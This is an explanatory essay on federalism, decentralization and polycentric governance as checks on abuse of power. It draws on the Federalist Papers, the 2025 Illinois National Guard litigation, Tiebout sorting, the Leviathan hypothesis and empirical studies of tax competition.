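# Federalism and polycentric governance as checks on concentrated power

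## What it means to disperse authority

Under federalism, a central government and constituent units (states, provinces, cantons or regions) each hold some final authority that the other cannot lawfully remove alone. The United States, Canada, Switzerland, Germany and India are federations. Federalism is the best-known way to spread authority over many governments or public bodies instead of placing it in one hierarchy.

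Political writers have long recommended dispersing authority to protect against the abuse of power. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that small republics joined in a league would check one another, since the others could step in if the rulers of one abused their position (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Federalism*, 2003). Critics reply that local rulers abuse power too, and that a weak central government leaves their victims with nobody to appeal to. Judging between the two sides requires defining the terms carefully, because "decentralized" and "abuse" can each mean several quite different things.

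### Unitary states, confederations and federations

In a unitary state, final authority lies with the central government. It may delegate many powers to cities and regions, but the national legislature can typically take them back at will. In a confederation, the common body depends on the member states, which delegate limited tasks to it, usually keep the right to leave, and can veto many of its decisions. Those decisions bind the member governments but do not apply directly to citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the North American states of 1776 to 1787 and Switzerland before 1848 as confederations and, with reservations, the European Union. In a federation, which falls between the two, both levels of government act directly on citizens, and a constitution typically fixes the division of authority so that neither level can change it alone.

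In 1964, the American political scientist William Riker defined federalism by three conditions: two levels of government rule the same land and people, each level has at least one area of action in which it is autonomous, and some guarantee protects each level's autonomy in its own sphere. The first condition excludes most confederations, because their common body governs member governments rather than people. The second is easy to meet, since one area of action is enough. The third excludes unitary states whose local councils, however active, lack guaranteed autonomy.

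Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova quote this definition in *Designing Federalism* (2004) but doubt that any definition could sort the world's states cleanly. Some regions of Spain and Ukraine have autonomy, although neither country's constitution mentions federalism. The United States has had the same constitution since 1789, but state and local revenues far exceeded national revenues in the nineteenth century and no longer do. Among countries everyone counts as federations, the lower levels' share of government revenue in 1997 ranged from 6 percent in Belgium to 52 percent in Canada.

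Under a second test, from Rodden's *Comparative Federalism and Decentralization* (2004), a relationship is federal when the center needs the consent or active cooperation of the units for at least some of its decisions. If the center can get everything it wants by administrative order, there is no bargain between them. This test can identify cases that someone reading only constitutions would miss. Canada's provinces, for instance, have no formal veto in the national legislature, but the Canadian government often cannot carry out its policies without striking deals with them.

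### What a center can hand down

Decentralization is a looser term than federalism. It means the placing of decisions, money or elected offices below the central government, which may be able to take them back. Falleti (2004), in *A Sequential Theory of Decentralization*, separates three kinds by what the center hands down:

- Administrative decentralization transfers the running of services such as schools, hospitals or housing, with or without the right to decide policy and with or without the money to pay for them.
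- Fiscal decentralization raises the revenues of lower governments or their freedom to tax, for example through larger grants or new local taxes.
- Political decentralization opens offices to local choice, as when voters begin to elect a governor whom the president used to appoint.

Of administrative, fiscal and political decentralization, only the political kind, which makes local offices elected, reliably makes local officials more independent. A province that receives its schools without the funds to run them will depend more than before on the next grant from the capital, and a poor town that receives the right to tax may lack the staff to collect anything. Falleti infers this from what national and local leaders will want. Presidents would rather give away duties than money, and money rather than elected offices; governors and mayors have the opposite preferences. In Colombia, where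 elections came first, governors and mayors gained autonomy. In Argentina, where the duties came first, they gained little or no power relative to the president. These are the two extreme cases among four countries, so they illustrate the mechanism better than they prove it.

Money is the easiest of the three to count, but it is a misleading measure of who holds authority. In Denmark, a unitary state, local governments accounted for 64.3 percent of all public spending in 2023, according to *Revenues and spending by level of government* from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich democracies. In New Zealand, the central government accounted for 87.8 percent. In Austria, a federation, governments below the center accounted for only 35.6 percent in 2018, according to OECD figures. The OECD cautions that spending shares do not show who has the power to decide.

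The Danish figure overstates local authority. Rodden notes that the Danish center tightly regulates almost every aspect of local finance. In the 1990s, Danish local governments had no taxes for which they controlled both the rate and the base, while Canadian provinces and municipalities controlled both for about 30 percent of Canada's tax revenue. Spending is an even more misleading measure of dispersed authority for Nigeria, which ranked seventh in the world for decentralized spending in the same decade, when a military government ruled and the states were little more than administrative outposts.

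Schneider (2002), in *Decentralisation*, tested the threefold division statistically on data from 68 countries and found the dimensions related but distinct. He warns that a country may score high on one and low on another, so researchers who add the scores, or pick one without saying so, will draw wrong conclusions about what decentralization does. He also uses "administrative" differently from Falleti. For Schneider it means the autonomy of lower governments from central control, which Falleti's administrative decentralization may leave unchanged or even reduce.

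### Power lent and power held

The most important distinction for the question of abuse is whether a central government can take back the authority it has handed down. Aranson (1990), in *Federalism*, calls the arrangement "contingent decentralization" if it can and, following the political scientist Martin Diamond, "constitutional decentralization" if it cannot. American cities are an example of the contingent kind, since state governments decide how much authority they have and sometimes where their boundaries run. The states themselves hold their authority under the national constitution, and Congress may not withdraw it just because it now finds another division more convenient.

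Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin, as summarized by the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, think nobody in the modern United States should want rigid, constitutionally guaranteed federalism. They argue that a rational national legislature can secure every supposed benefit of federalism without that guarantee by letting states decide whatever they decide best.

Aranson had already given two reasons for doubting this. The first is that central officials see their own costs and benefits far better than those of people elsewhere, so they tend to overrate centralization even when they mean well. The second concerns motive. If governments mainly serve the public, a flexible division of power is better, because a well-meaning center can adjust it as circumstances change. But if officials mainly pursue private interests, the center will adjust the division to suit itself, and people can hardly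 rely on its judgment about how much power to lend. Much of the disagreement over federalism depends on which of these descriptions of government people believe.

In practice, the center's power to take back authority is a matter of degree. The economist Vernon Henderson coded 43 countries by whether the central government had a legal right to override local decisions easily. By Rodden's account, 21 percent of the central governments lacked that right in 1975 and 60 percent lacked it in 1995. *Self-Rule and Shared Rule*, published by 50 Shades of Federalism, describes a scale that awards points for regional institutions and reserves its top score on that dimension for general-purpose administrations free of a central veto. Law and practice can also diverge. India's prime minister has constitutional authority to dismiss state governments, but prime ministers have used it less and less, even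 though the text hasn't changed. A written guarantee may also fail without any change in the text, so it matters a great deal whether officials have their own reasons to respect it.

Polycentric governance and subsidiarity are two other ways to disperse authority, and neither has to follow the division between a nation and its states. In polycentric governance, many formally independent decision-making centers overlap and adjust to one another under shared rules. The idea goes back to Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, who wrote about American metropolitan areas in 1961. *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance* (McGinnis 2015) quotes their caution that whether such centers really work as a system is a question of fact in each case. Subsidiarity is the principle that a task belongs to the lowest level able to do it adequately.

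### Three kinds of abuse

"Abuse of power" is at least as slippery as "decentralization". Writers on federalism often run together three things that can occur separately.

Usurpation occurs when officials take power that does not belong to them. A president who cancels an election usurps power even if he steals nothing. Extraction occurs when officials use their office to take wealth from the public, through corruption or excessive taxation. A customs chief who lives on bribes extracts wealth without changing the constitution. Oppression of a minority occurs when a group that lacks the votes or the force to defend itself is denied rights or fair treatment. A legislature can oppress a minority by proper majority vote, within its legal powers and without corruption.

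An arrangement may reduce one of these dangers and increase another. The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the American constitution in 1787, feared usurpation, in which the center would gradually absorb the powers of the states. A firm guarantee of state authority addresses that fear. James Madison, who helped draft the constitution, worried more about oppression, and argued in *Federalist* No. 10 that an unjust project was more likely to capture a single state than the whole Union. A firm guarantee increases that danger because it stops the center from intervening against the local majority. American states used their protected authority to maintain slavery and later segregation. But the same division of authority let some northern states offer Black Americans a limited freedom that the national government of the day did not secure, so it both worsened and eased oppression. *Federalism and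 Freedom* (2001) therefore questions whether moving authority from Washington to the states systematically protects liberty.

Aranson reports an argument about rents, the extra income that a group gains when government shields it from competition. A state that tries to raise wages through compulsory union membership will lose employers to states that do not, so those who want such a rule do better to seek it from the national government. Patients and legal clients cannot shop across state lines so easily, so doctors and lawyers can collect rents through local regulators. Moving power downward therefore removes the unions' opportunity to collect rents but not that of doctors and lawyers. When several levels of government share authority, officials at each level may also demand a bribe from the same firm without regard for what the others have already taken.

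The three kinds also differ in how easily people can agree that one has occurred. To agree that a power has been usurped, people must first agree on who rightfully holds it, and in a federation that is often in dispute. Federal courts decide where the boundary runs, and their rulings often lead to some centralization, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One side will regard such a ruling as interpretation, while the other will regard it as usurpation.

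### Five centers or one

Dividing authority among several centers can make total abuse less likely but some abuse more likely. The author's own example, which isn't based on data, illustrates this. Suppose that any center of authority has a 0.1 probability of abusing its power in a given period. In a country with one center, the probability of abuse is 0.1, and the abuse is total because that center holds all authority. If five independent centers share the same authority equally, the probability that all five abuse their power is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

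| | One center | Five independent centers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one center abuses its power | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Centers holding most of the authority do | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Every center does | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Expected share of authority abused | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Dispersal makes total abuse far rarer, but makes abuse by at least one center about four times as common. On average, the same fraction of all authority is abused under either arrangement (last row), so the case for five centers depends on how harm grows with the share abused. Five centers are better if total abuse is more than five times as bad as abuse by one of the five, and harm grows at an increasing rate in between. That is plausible for usurpation, because a ruler who controls everything also controls the courts and elections that might have removed him. It is much less plausible for a minority that lives wholly inside one of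 the five territories. Its members face the same 0.1 probability of abuse as before, and four decent governments elsewhere do little for them unless they can move or get help. If everyone is instead subject to all five centers, each person faces at least one abusive center with probability 0.41, though each center controls a smaller part of that person's life.

This advantage depends on failures being independent, and most of it would disappear if one party or one panic took hold of every center at once. The calculation also assumes that dividing authority leaves each center's temptation at 0.1, but rivalry might lower it and the ease of capturing a small government might raise it.

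There are four competing views of what dispersing authority does. The first is that two levels of government each protect citizens from the other. The second is that competition between jurisdictions restrains rulers because people and capital can leave. The third is that many overlapping centers of authority govern better than one, and the fourth is that people need a strong central government to protect them from local rulers. Proponents of these views disagree about whether a division of power can be self-enforcing, stop would-be autocrats or reduce corruption, and about which level or kind of body should handle a given task.

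## The view that two levels of government guard against each other

*The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that defended the proposed American constitution in 1787 and 1788, makes the classic case for this view. Anti-Federalists feared that the national government would usurp the powers of the states. *The Federalist* replied that state governments would notice any such attempt, organize against it and have the means to defeat it, and that citizens could back either level of government against the other.

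### From alarm to resistance

In *Federalist No. 28*, Hamilton begins with a country that has only one government. If its rulers seize power unlawfully, the citizens have no district governments to act through. They must "rush tumultuously to arms, without concert, without system", while the usurpers keep the legal offices and can crush the opposition early.

State legislatures make it easier to organize resistance to the national government. Their members are better informed than private citizens, so they can detect danger at a distance. They already hold office and have the public's trust, so they can adopt a plan at once without first having to build an organization. They can also communicate with other states and combine forces. A national army that subdues one state must then leave to fight elsewhere, which allows resistance to revive in the state it left.

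Hamilton expected the national and state governments to be equally ready to check each other's abuses of power. He argued that citizens whose rights were invaded by one government could use the other "as the instrument of redress", provided they understood their rights and were willing to defend them.

Madison, in *Federalist No. 46*, explains why the states would usually win a contest with the federal government and why it would rarely come to fighting. People would feel closer to their state governments, which offered more jobs, dealt with everyday affairs and employed people they knew. An unpopular national measure would therefore meet public hostility, refusals to work with federal officers, a disapproving governor and obstructive state laws. One large state could create serious obstacles this way, and several neighboring states could create obstacles the federal government would be unwilling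 to face. A general attack on state authority would alarm every state, and the states would plan their resistance together.

Madison compared military strength only after describing steps the states could take short of force. He estimated that a country could keep at most one person in a hundred under arms, which for the United States meant an army of 25,000 to 30,000. The states could oppose it with a militia of nearly half a million, about seventeen times his higher figure for the army, led by officers the states appointed. This comparison has aged much worse than the steps short of force. Its numbers are long out of date, and federal law now lets the president take command of the militia's successor, the National Guard, in some circumstances.

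### Why officials would bother

State officials who notice the central government taking authority that belongs to the states still need a reason to resist. In *The Federalist 51*, Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He did not count on officeholders' virtue, and argued that each should have the legal means to resist intrusion and a personal interest in using them.

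Madison extended his reasoning about the branches of a single government to the nation and the states. In a single republic, the people give all power to one government and rely on its branches to restrain one another. In the American system, they first divide power between two governments, then divide each government's share among its branches. Madison called the result a "double security", because the two governments control each other while each also controls itself.

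The double security protects people from their rulers. To protect minorities from majorities, Madison relied instead on the size and variety of the Union, as he had in *Federalist* No. 10. He predicted that if Rhode Island were left to itself, majorities there would oppress minorities so much that the state's factions would soon call for a ruler independent of the people.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a Frenchman who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, saw local government as the place where citizens could learn to meet Hamilton's condition. In *Democracy in America*, he held that local assemblies are the strength of free nations and that town meetings do for liberty what primary schools do for learning. People who have run a town together know how to call a meeting, choose leaders and carry out a decision, which are the skills that Hamilton's disorganized citizens lacked. Tocqueville also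 warned that local freedom is easily destroyed until long habit has made it part of a people's customs. Arthur Goldhammer, in an essay in Goldhammer and Welch's *Tocqueville for Troubled Times* (2021), stresses a more sober lesson. He argues that local politics taught most citizens the limits of political power, including the limits of what they could achieve themselves. That would make them less likely to follow a would-be savior, but it wouldn't quite train them to resist one.

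### What states can do now

The modern tools mostly build on Madison's "refusal to co-operate", which two Supreme Court decisions protect under the Constitution. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court struck down a federal requirement that local law enforcement chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion quoted Madison's passage on double security. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that prohibited states from authorizing sports betting. It reasoned that forbidding a legislature to pass a law is as much a command as ordering it to pass one.

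Under this rule against commandeering, Congress may regulate people and firms directly and send federal agents to enforce its laws, but it may not order state legislatures or officers to regulate or enforce on its behalf. To pursue an unpopular policy, the national government must therefore pay for its own enforcement or persuade the states to help. Congress can still displace state law with valid federal law, a power at issue in the dispute over state AI laws, and it can offer states money with conditions.

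States can also resist from inside federal programs. Many large programs, from health insurance to pollution control, depend on state officials to run them. These officials can adjust a program, delay it or openly dissent from it, and the federal government can't easily replace them. The legal scholars Jessica Bulman-Pozen and Heather Gerken called this "uncooperative federalism" in 2009. *Agonistic Federalism*, a Texas Law Review article on the conflicts of the second Trump administration, gives an example from the first. States helped run the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and their involvement slowed the administration's efforts to dismantle it.

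Lawsuits have become the states' most visible tool for checking the federal government. When the White House budget office froze a wide range of federal payments in January 2025, twenty-two states, the District of Columbia and the governor of Kentucky sued, and a federal court in Rhode Island issued a preliminary injunction. Private groups won similar orders, but a state can bring claims that they can't, such as the claim that the federal government is using money to coerce the state's legislature.

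A party that has lost power in Washington can still govern in states where it holds office. Its governors and attorneys general keep budgets, staff and a public platform, and can show voters an alternative. Bulman-Pozen calls this "partisan federalism" and argues that states check the national government because they provide a durable structure for competition between the parties.

### The National Guard in Chicago

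On October 4, 2025, President Donald Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service, over the governor's objection. Federal immigration enforcement had met protests and some violence around Chicago, and he said the troops would protect federal personnel and property. The next day, his administration federalized members of the Texas Guard and sent them to Chicago. Guard members ordinarily serve under their state's governor, but the statute Trump relied on, 10 U.S.C. 12406(3), lets the president take command of them if he is "unable with the regular forces" to enforce federal law.

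Illinois and Chicago sued, and District Judge April Perry blocked both the federalization of the Guard and its deployment. The administration argued that an 1827 decision, *Martin v. Mott*, barred courts from reviewing the president's judgment. As the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Illinois v. Trump* recounts, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected that argument on October 16 because *Mott* had prevented individual militiamen, not courts, from second-guessing a call-up. Even with the deference they owed the president, the judges found too little evidence that he was unable to execute the law. They let the Guard remain under federal control but continued to block its deployment.

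The case then turned on the meaning of "regular forces," which neither side had been arguing about. The Supreme Court's *Order in Pending Case* (2025), issued on October 29, told the parties to brief whether the term meant the regular military. Illinois' *Supplemental Letter Brief* (2025) argued that it did, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *Supplemental Letter Brief* (2025) argued that the term meant civilian officers such as immigration agents.

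On December 23, by six votes to three, the justices refused to suspend Judge Perry's order. The majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) proceeds in steps:

1. "Regular forces" likely means the military, so the president must be unable to execute the laws with the military before he can call up the Guard under this provision.
2. That test makes sense only where the military could lawfully execute the laws in the first place. The Posse Comitatus Act, a statute of 1878, forbids this unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it.
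3. The administration named no authorizing statute. It claimed an inherent presidential power to protect federal personnel and property, and said that such protection does not count as executing the laws.
4. If protection isn't executing the laws, then a statute about executing the laws doesn't authorize a call-up for protection either.

The ruling was preliminary, and the majority left open whether courts may review a president's factual findings. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result only because the president had not yet determined that the military was inadequate. He worried about the majority's broader reasoning. Under it, he wrote, the president presumably could not use this provision to send the Guard even if a mob threatened a federal courthouse and soldiers couldn't arrive in time.

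Trump then announced that he would withdraw the federalized Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, Oregon, but promised to return "perhaps in a much different and stronger form", as Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* reports. The plaintiffs' *Motion seeking summary affirmance and vacatur of partial stay pending appeal*, filed on January 12, 2026, asked the Seventh Circuit to end the remaining federal control of the Guard. Nine days later, the parties agreed to dismiss the appeal. In February, the administration also dropped its appeal over Portland.

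Two legal routes remain. The president could invoke the Insurrection Act, which permits the domestic use of soldiers or federalized Guard members, in some circumstances without a request from the state. He threatened to do so in January 2026 during protests in Minneapolis, after an immigration officer killed Renee Good there. He could also send regular troops on the claimed inherent power alone. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Redefining Executive Force After Trump v. Illinois* argues that the decision may push presidents toward the Insurrection Act. Just Security sees obstacles on both routes. The administration had told the justices that regular soldiers were so poorly suited to the task that using them could "significantly impede" immigration enforcement, and it would have difficulty explaining that statement if it later deployed them.

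### How much the state contributed

Illinois contributed mainly by bringing the case. It had a direct interest in who commanded its Guard, lawyers ready to act within days, and a factual argument that persuaded both the trial judge and the Seventh Circuit. Those rulings blocked the deployment of troops for more than two months before the Supreme Court acted.

Judge Perry, not Illinois, developed the argument that prevailed, concluding from the statute's history that "regular forces" meant the military. Marty Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, supported that reading in a brief to the Supreme Court. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito complained that Illinois had given up the argument "three times over": it accepted the opposite reading in the trial court, declined to defend Perry's on appeal and left the point unchallenged before the justices.

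The other lawsuits also suggest that a state's determination was not enough to stop a deployment. California and Oregon made much the same factual case as Illinois and won before trial judges, but panels of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that those judges had deferred too little to the president. Judges also blocked deployments in Memphis and Washington, D.C. (Wise and Fischer, 2025, *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment*), but an appeals court suspended the Washington ruling. Washington is a federal district without a governor, so statehood may have helped Illinois, though one comparison can't establish that.

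Both halves of Madison's double security were needed here. Illinois contested the president's action, and the judiciary, a branch of the national government, stopped it. If the justices had deferred to the president as the Ninth Circuit panels did, Illinois could only have protested and refused to cooperate. The result also depended on the president's compliance, since the Court has no troops to enforce its orders.

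### Party loyalty and ambition

Critics can point out that states now resist mainly when the other party holds the White House. *Agonistic Federalism* observes that the coalitions suing the second Trump administration include Democratic states but no Republican ones. The article defines agonistic federalism as a zero-sum, "no-holds-barred" contest between the national government and the states, driven by partisan antagonism. Each side wants the power to decide as well as its preferred policy. The article describes the federal government as the aggressor so far. The administration has cut off unrelated funds to punish state policies, withdrawn services that states relied on, and brought criminal charges against state officials. But the article expects states to face pressure to retaliate in kind, perhaps by withholding tax payments or arresting federal agents, and warns that cycles of retaliation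 could end in violence.

If governors resist the federal government out of party loyalty, their resistance looks like a poor guarantee of liberty, because a governor who denounces federal overreach under one president may welcome it under the next.

Madison's mechanism withstands much of this objection because it depends only on ambition. He designed it to supply "by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives", and *Federalist* No. 46 even lists "party attachments" among the ties that would bind people to their states. An attorney general who sues to advance her career can still obtain an order that protects people who will never vote for her. In 1798, Madison himself used state government both to serve his party and to defend free speech, when he and Thomas Jefferson drafted resolutions for Virginia and Kentucky against the Sedition Act, which the governing Federalists were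 using to prosecute their critics.

Ambition can lead states to resist the federal government for bad causes as well as good ones, though. In the 1850s, judges in Wisconsin and Ohio held the federal Fugitive Slave Act invalid, and crowds in northern states obstructed the return of people who had escaped slavery. South Carolina had claimed a power to nullify federal tariffs two decades earlier, and in 1852 a convention there affirmed a right to secede. Whether state resistance protects liberty depends on what the state wants to do with the power it keeps.

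Party loyalty is a bigger problem for Madison's prediction of a general alarm. He expected voters to be attached to their states and every state to see an attack on one as a threat to all. *Agonistic Federalism* notes that even city elections now tend to follow national party brands. An official's career then depends more on the party than on the state's powers, and states governed by the president's party have reason to stay quiet. They may even benefit from other states' resistance. When Democratic states win a court order restoring federal money to everyone, Republican states recover their funds without opposing their own president. Partisan ambition can therefore act as a check only while the opposition holds enough states to resist, and game theorists have modeled when such partial resistance is enough.

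A president can also choose targets so that most states never feel threatened. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the administration froze or canceled about $27.2 billion intended for Democratic states and $739 million intended for Republican ones.

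## The view that competition between jurisdictions disciplines rulers

Proponents of the competition view argue that rulers take less and govern better when the people, firms and capital they tax can move to another jurisdiction, an option economists call exit. On this view, nobody has to resist the ruler, whereas Madison relied on the officials of one government to resist those of another. A governor who keeps losing taxpayers to the next state has a reason to change course even if nobody sues or votes against him. The view is mainly about extraction and has less to offer against usurpation or the oppression of people who can't move.

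### Moving as a way of voting

A whole community shares public goods such as parks and police protection, so people have a reason to understate how much they value them and let others pay. Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had concluded that no market could reveal how much of these goods people want. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, the economist Charles Tiebout (1956) replied that this conclusion held for national governments but not necessarily for local ones. A family that chooses a suburb for its schools reveals its preferences by moving, much as a shopper does by buying.

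His model makes seven assumptions:

1. Residents can move freely and go where the mix of taxes and services suits them best.
2. They know how communities differ.
3. They have many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody to a place. Everyone might, for example, live on dividends.
5. One community's services neither help nor harm its neighbors.
6. Each community has an optimal size, at which its services cost least per resident, because some resource such as a beach is fixed.
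7. Communities below that size try to attract residents, and communities above it try to lose them.

Residents sort themselves into communities that suit them. If lifeguards across the country win higher wages, taxes rise in beach towns, and people who care little for beaches may leave. How many leave depends on the cost of moving. Residents will put up with waste as long as it costs them less than moving would, so local officials can misgovern more when moving is expensive.

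Tiebout assumed that efficient managers or competition from other communities would keep costs to a minimum, though he was not writing about abuse of power. In a footnote, he added that a city manager who can't keep costs as low as those of similar communities "will find himself out of a job." *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2006) describes how later economists extended this idea, arguing that competition drives out local officials who waste money or seek excessive political rents, just as it drives out badly run firms. The comparison is imperfect, because a badly run town keeps its land and can go on taxing whoever remains.

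*Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) reports mixed evidence that people sort themselves this way. Incomes vary less within school districts in metropolitan areas that have more districts, and people have moved into areas where toxic pollution fell. But Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf found that communities had become more alike over decades when sorting should have had the opposite effect. Theory also offers less support than Tiebout hoped, because majority voting can leave people in towns of the wrong size with neighbors who want different services, even when everyone can move freely.

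### A ruler who wants only revenue

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people's ability to leave a jurisdiction restrains its government. They modeled government as a Leviathan that collects as much revenue as it can. *Government Size and Decentralization* (Joulfaian and Marlow 1990) describes Brennan and Buchanan's analogy with a private monopoly, in which competition between governments limits the revenue they collect, just as competition between firms limits prices. The Leviathan hypothesis is that government will be smaller where many jurisdictions compete for the same tax base.

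In an invented example, two neighboring territories would each produce an income of 100 if their rulers took nothing. Each percentage point of tax lowers a territory's income by 1, because people work and invest less. If nobody can leave, a ruler who wants the most revenue sets a rate of 50 percent. The territory produces 50, and he takes 25.

Once the border opens, 3 units of income move to the lower-tax side for each percentage point of difference between the two rulers' tax rates. If both start at 50 percent, one ruler can raise his revenue from 25 to 39 by cutting his rate to about 31 percent, because income moves in from next door. His neighbor then has to cut too. The undercutting stops when both charge 20 percent, because a further cut would lose more revenue from existing taxpayers than it would gain from new ones.

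| In each territory | Without exit | With exit |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 50% | 20% |
| Income produced | 50 | 80 |
| Ruler's revenue | 25 | 16 |
| Income left to residents | 25 | 64 |

In the final outcome, the two rates are equal and nobody has a reason to move, but the threat of exit is enough to restrain both rulers. If m units of income move for each percentage point of difference between the rates, both rulers end up charging 100/(2 + m) percent, so a rate of 10 percent requires m to be 8.

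The result also depends on the rulers competing. If they agreed to keep their rates at 50 percent, each would collect 25 again. Brennan and Buchanan thought that having a central government collect taxes and share the revenue among the states could work like a cartel, so they distrusted such arrangements.

### The conditions for useful competition

Many countries have provinces, but few have provinces that compete in the way this theory requires. Weingast (2007), in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, lists five conditions for what he calls market-preserving federalism:

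1. There is a hierarchy of governments, each with a defined scope of authority.
2. The lower governments have the main responsibility for regulating their economies and providing local services. Without that authority, they can't offer anything better than their neighbors do.
3. The national government maintains a common market in which goods, labor and capital can cross internal borders. A province that can block trade or movement can misgovern without losing its tax base.
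4. Every government faces a hard budget constraint, which means that it bears the financial consequences of its own decisions. If the center will cover a province's deficit, the province can keep subsidizing failing firms and paying off favored groups after taxpayers have left.
5. The center can't change the division of authority on its own. Carlos Salinas, Mexico's president from 1988 to 1994, removed more than half of the country's governors, and governors who can lose their jobs that way are unlikely to defy the president.

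Weingast adds that a province has little reason to help its economy grow if the center takes the resulting revenue. Suppose that reforms in one of Argentina's 23 provinces produce an extra peso of tax, which goes into a pool that the provinces share equally. The reforming province pays the full cost of the reforms and gets back about four centavos. Weingast also cites an estimate that Russian regional governments cut their transfers to a city by 90 kopecks for every extra ruble the city raised.

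### England, the United States and China

Weingast counts England as federal in practice, though not in law, from around 1700 to the mid-nineteenth century. Local justices of the peace administered much of the economic regulation, parishes paid for poor relief from their own taxes, and there were no internal customs barriers. Manufacturers could avoid the restrictive rules of the old chartered towns by setting up elsewhere. Birmingham and Manchester grew into industrial centers long before they received borough charters in 1838.

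England met the fifth condition least well, because Parliament could override any local authority by statute. The landowners who ran the counties also sat in Parliament, so local authority had political but not constitutional protection. Moving within England did nothing to limit national taxes, which rose steeply to pay for wars. The poor also could not move as freely as manufacturers, because a 1662 law allowed parishes to send back poor newcomers who might need relief.

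The nineteenth-century United States fits better. States regulated most economic activity and, by Weingast's account, kept nearly all of any increase in the revenue they raised. The Constitution barred them from taxing one another's goods. A hard budget constraint took longer to establish. Congress assumed the states' war debts in 1790 but refused to rescue the eight states that defaulted in the early 1840s. Many states then wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions. In the same national market, however, slaveholders could move enslaved people across state lines as property, while enslaved people had no right to leave and federal law required the return of those who escaped.

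China after 1980 shows that competition between provinces can exist under a dictatorship. Provinces gained wide authority over their economies and, from 1981 to 1992, kept on average 89 percent of each additional yuan they raised. Sixty-eight percent of provinces kept all of it. Weingast judges that the provinces had real authority over policy and a fairly hard budget constraint, but that some internal trade barriers remained and the security of the arrangement was in doubt.

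That doubt proved justified in 1994, when China's central government rewrote the tax system and its share of budget revenue rose from about 22 percent to about 56 percent in one year. Ordinary workers also could move between jurisdictions less easily than investors, because the household registration system made access to many public services depend on a person's place of origin.

Zhu and Krug (2004) argue in *Is China a Leviathan?* that fiscal decentralization held down the size of China's government during the reforms. Government revenue fell from about 31 percent of national output in 1978 to about 10 percent in the mid-1990s. But much of that fall came from shrinking profits at state enterprises, which had supplied much of the budget, so it overstates the effect of competition. Competition may have limited how much provincial governments extracted, but it left the Communist Party's monopoly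 on power intact.

### The fragmentation of Europe

Some historians apply the same reasoning to Europe as a whole. Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that Europe gained from its division into rival states. After the fall of Rome, no ruler controlled most of the continent for long, so merchants, craftsmen and religious minorities had more places to take their money and skills than the subjects of a unified empire did.

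The flight of the Huguenots, France's Protestants, gives this argument some support. When Louis XIV ended their legal toleration in 1685, well over 100,000 left for England, the Dutch Republic and the German states. Within weeks, the ruler of Brandenburg offered refugees tax exemptions. Emigration protected many of those who left, but the loss of skilled taxpayers didn't persuade Louis to change his policy. He forbade ordinary Protestants to leave, and most of them stayed.

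The main counterargument is that Europe's rulers also competed for territory, which led them to tax more heavily. Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) traces how preparation for war led rulers to build armies and the administrations that taxed people to pay for them. Historians estimate that by the late eighteenth century, British taxes took more than a tenth of national income, while those of unified China took only a few percent.

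Defenders of this view can answer that Parliament consented to Britain's taxes, which paid for a state that protected property. That may be right, but it credits representation more than exit with restraining rulers. The counterargument is weaker against federations, because a common army and a common market can let members compete for taxpayers without fighting each other.

### The search for a smaller government

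Wallace Oates tested the Leviathan hypothesis in 1985. He compared 43 countries, and separately the American states, to see whether government took a smaller share of income where taxing and spending were less centralized. He found no clear relationship in either group.

One problem with such tests is that decentralized spending isn't the same as tax competition. Rodden (2003) reasoned in *Reviving Leviathan* that decentralization should restrain spending where state and local governments set their own taxes, especially on things that can move. Governors who spend grants from the central government don't lose that money when a factory leaves.

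*New Evidence on Fiscal Decentralization and the Size of Government* (2005) supports this prediction with data from 18 mostly rich countries. Decentralized taxation was associated with a smaller public sector, while decentralized spending was associated with a larger one. But the smaller public sector seemed to come from lower social security transfers, which many citizens value, so a smaller government may not be less abusive.

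Qiao, Ding and Liu found that decentralization was associated with smaller government across 76 countries between 1972 and 2013, and that the relationship was weaker in more democratic countries. One possible reason is that the option to move elsewhere matters most where voters have the least control. But countries that decentralize differ in many other ways, so the correlation can't establish that this option was the cause.

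Even if competition between jurisdictions does make government smaller, this would not show that it disciplines rulers. Tax competition also lowers the taxes of honest governments, which then provide too few public services. We should therefore expect smaller government whether competition restrains greedy rulers or underfunds good ones, as Oates himself noted in 1985.

Brülhart and Jametti (2007), in *Does Tax Competition Tame the Leviathan?*, found a way to separate the two. They compared Swiss municipalities where citizens decide local tax matters directly with those where elected officials have more say, assuming that these officials have more room to pursue revenue for its own sake. They then examined how tax rates varied with a municipality's size relative to its canton, since relatively smaller municipalities face more competition.

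Small size affects a municipality's taxes in two opposite ways. A small municipality loses more of its tax base when it raises its rate, which pushes taxes down. But it also bears less of the damage when its taxes shrink a base it shares with a higher government, which pushes taxes up. Among the municipalities under direct democracy, smaller ones had higher taxes, so the second effect was stronger, and taxes were probably already too high. Among those where officials had more say, smaller ones had lower taxes. In Brülhart and Jametti's model, this second pattern means that competition is correcting excessive taxation and making residents better off.

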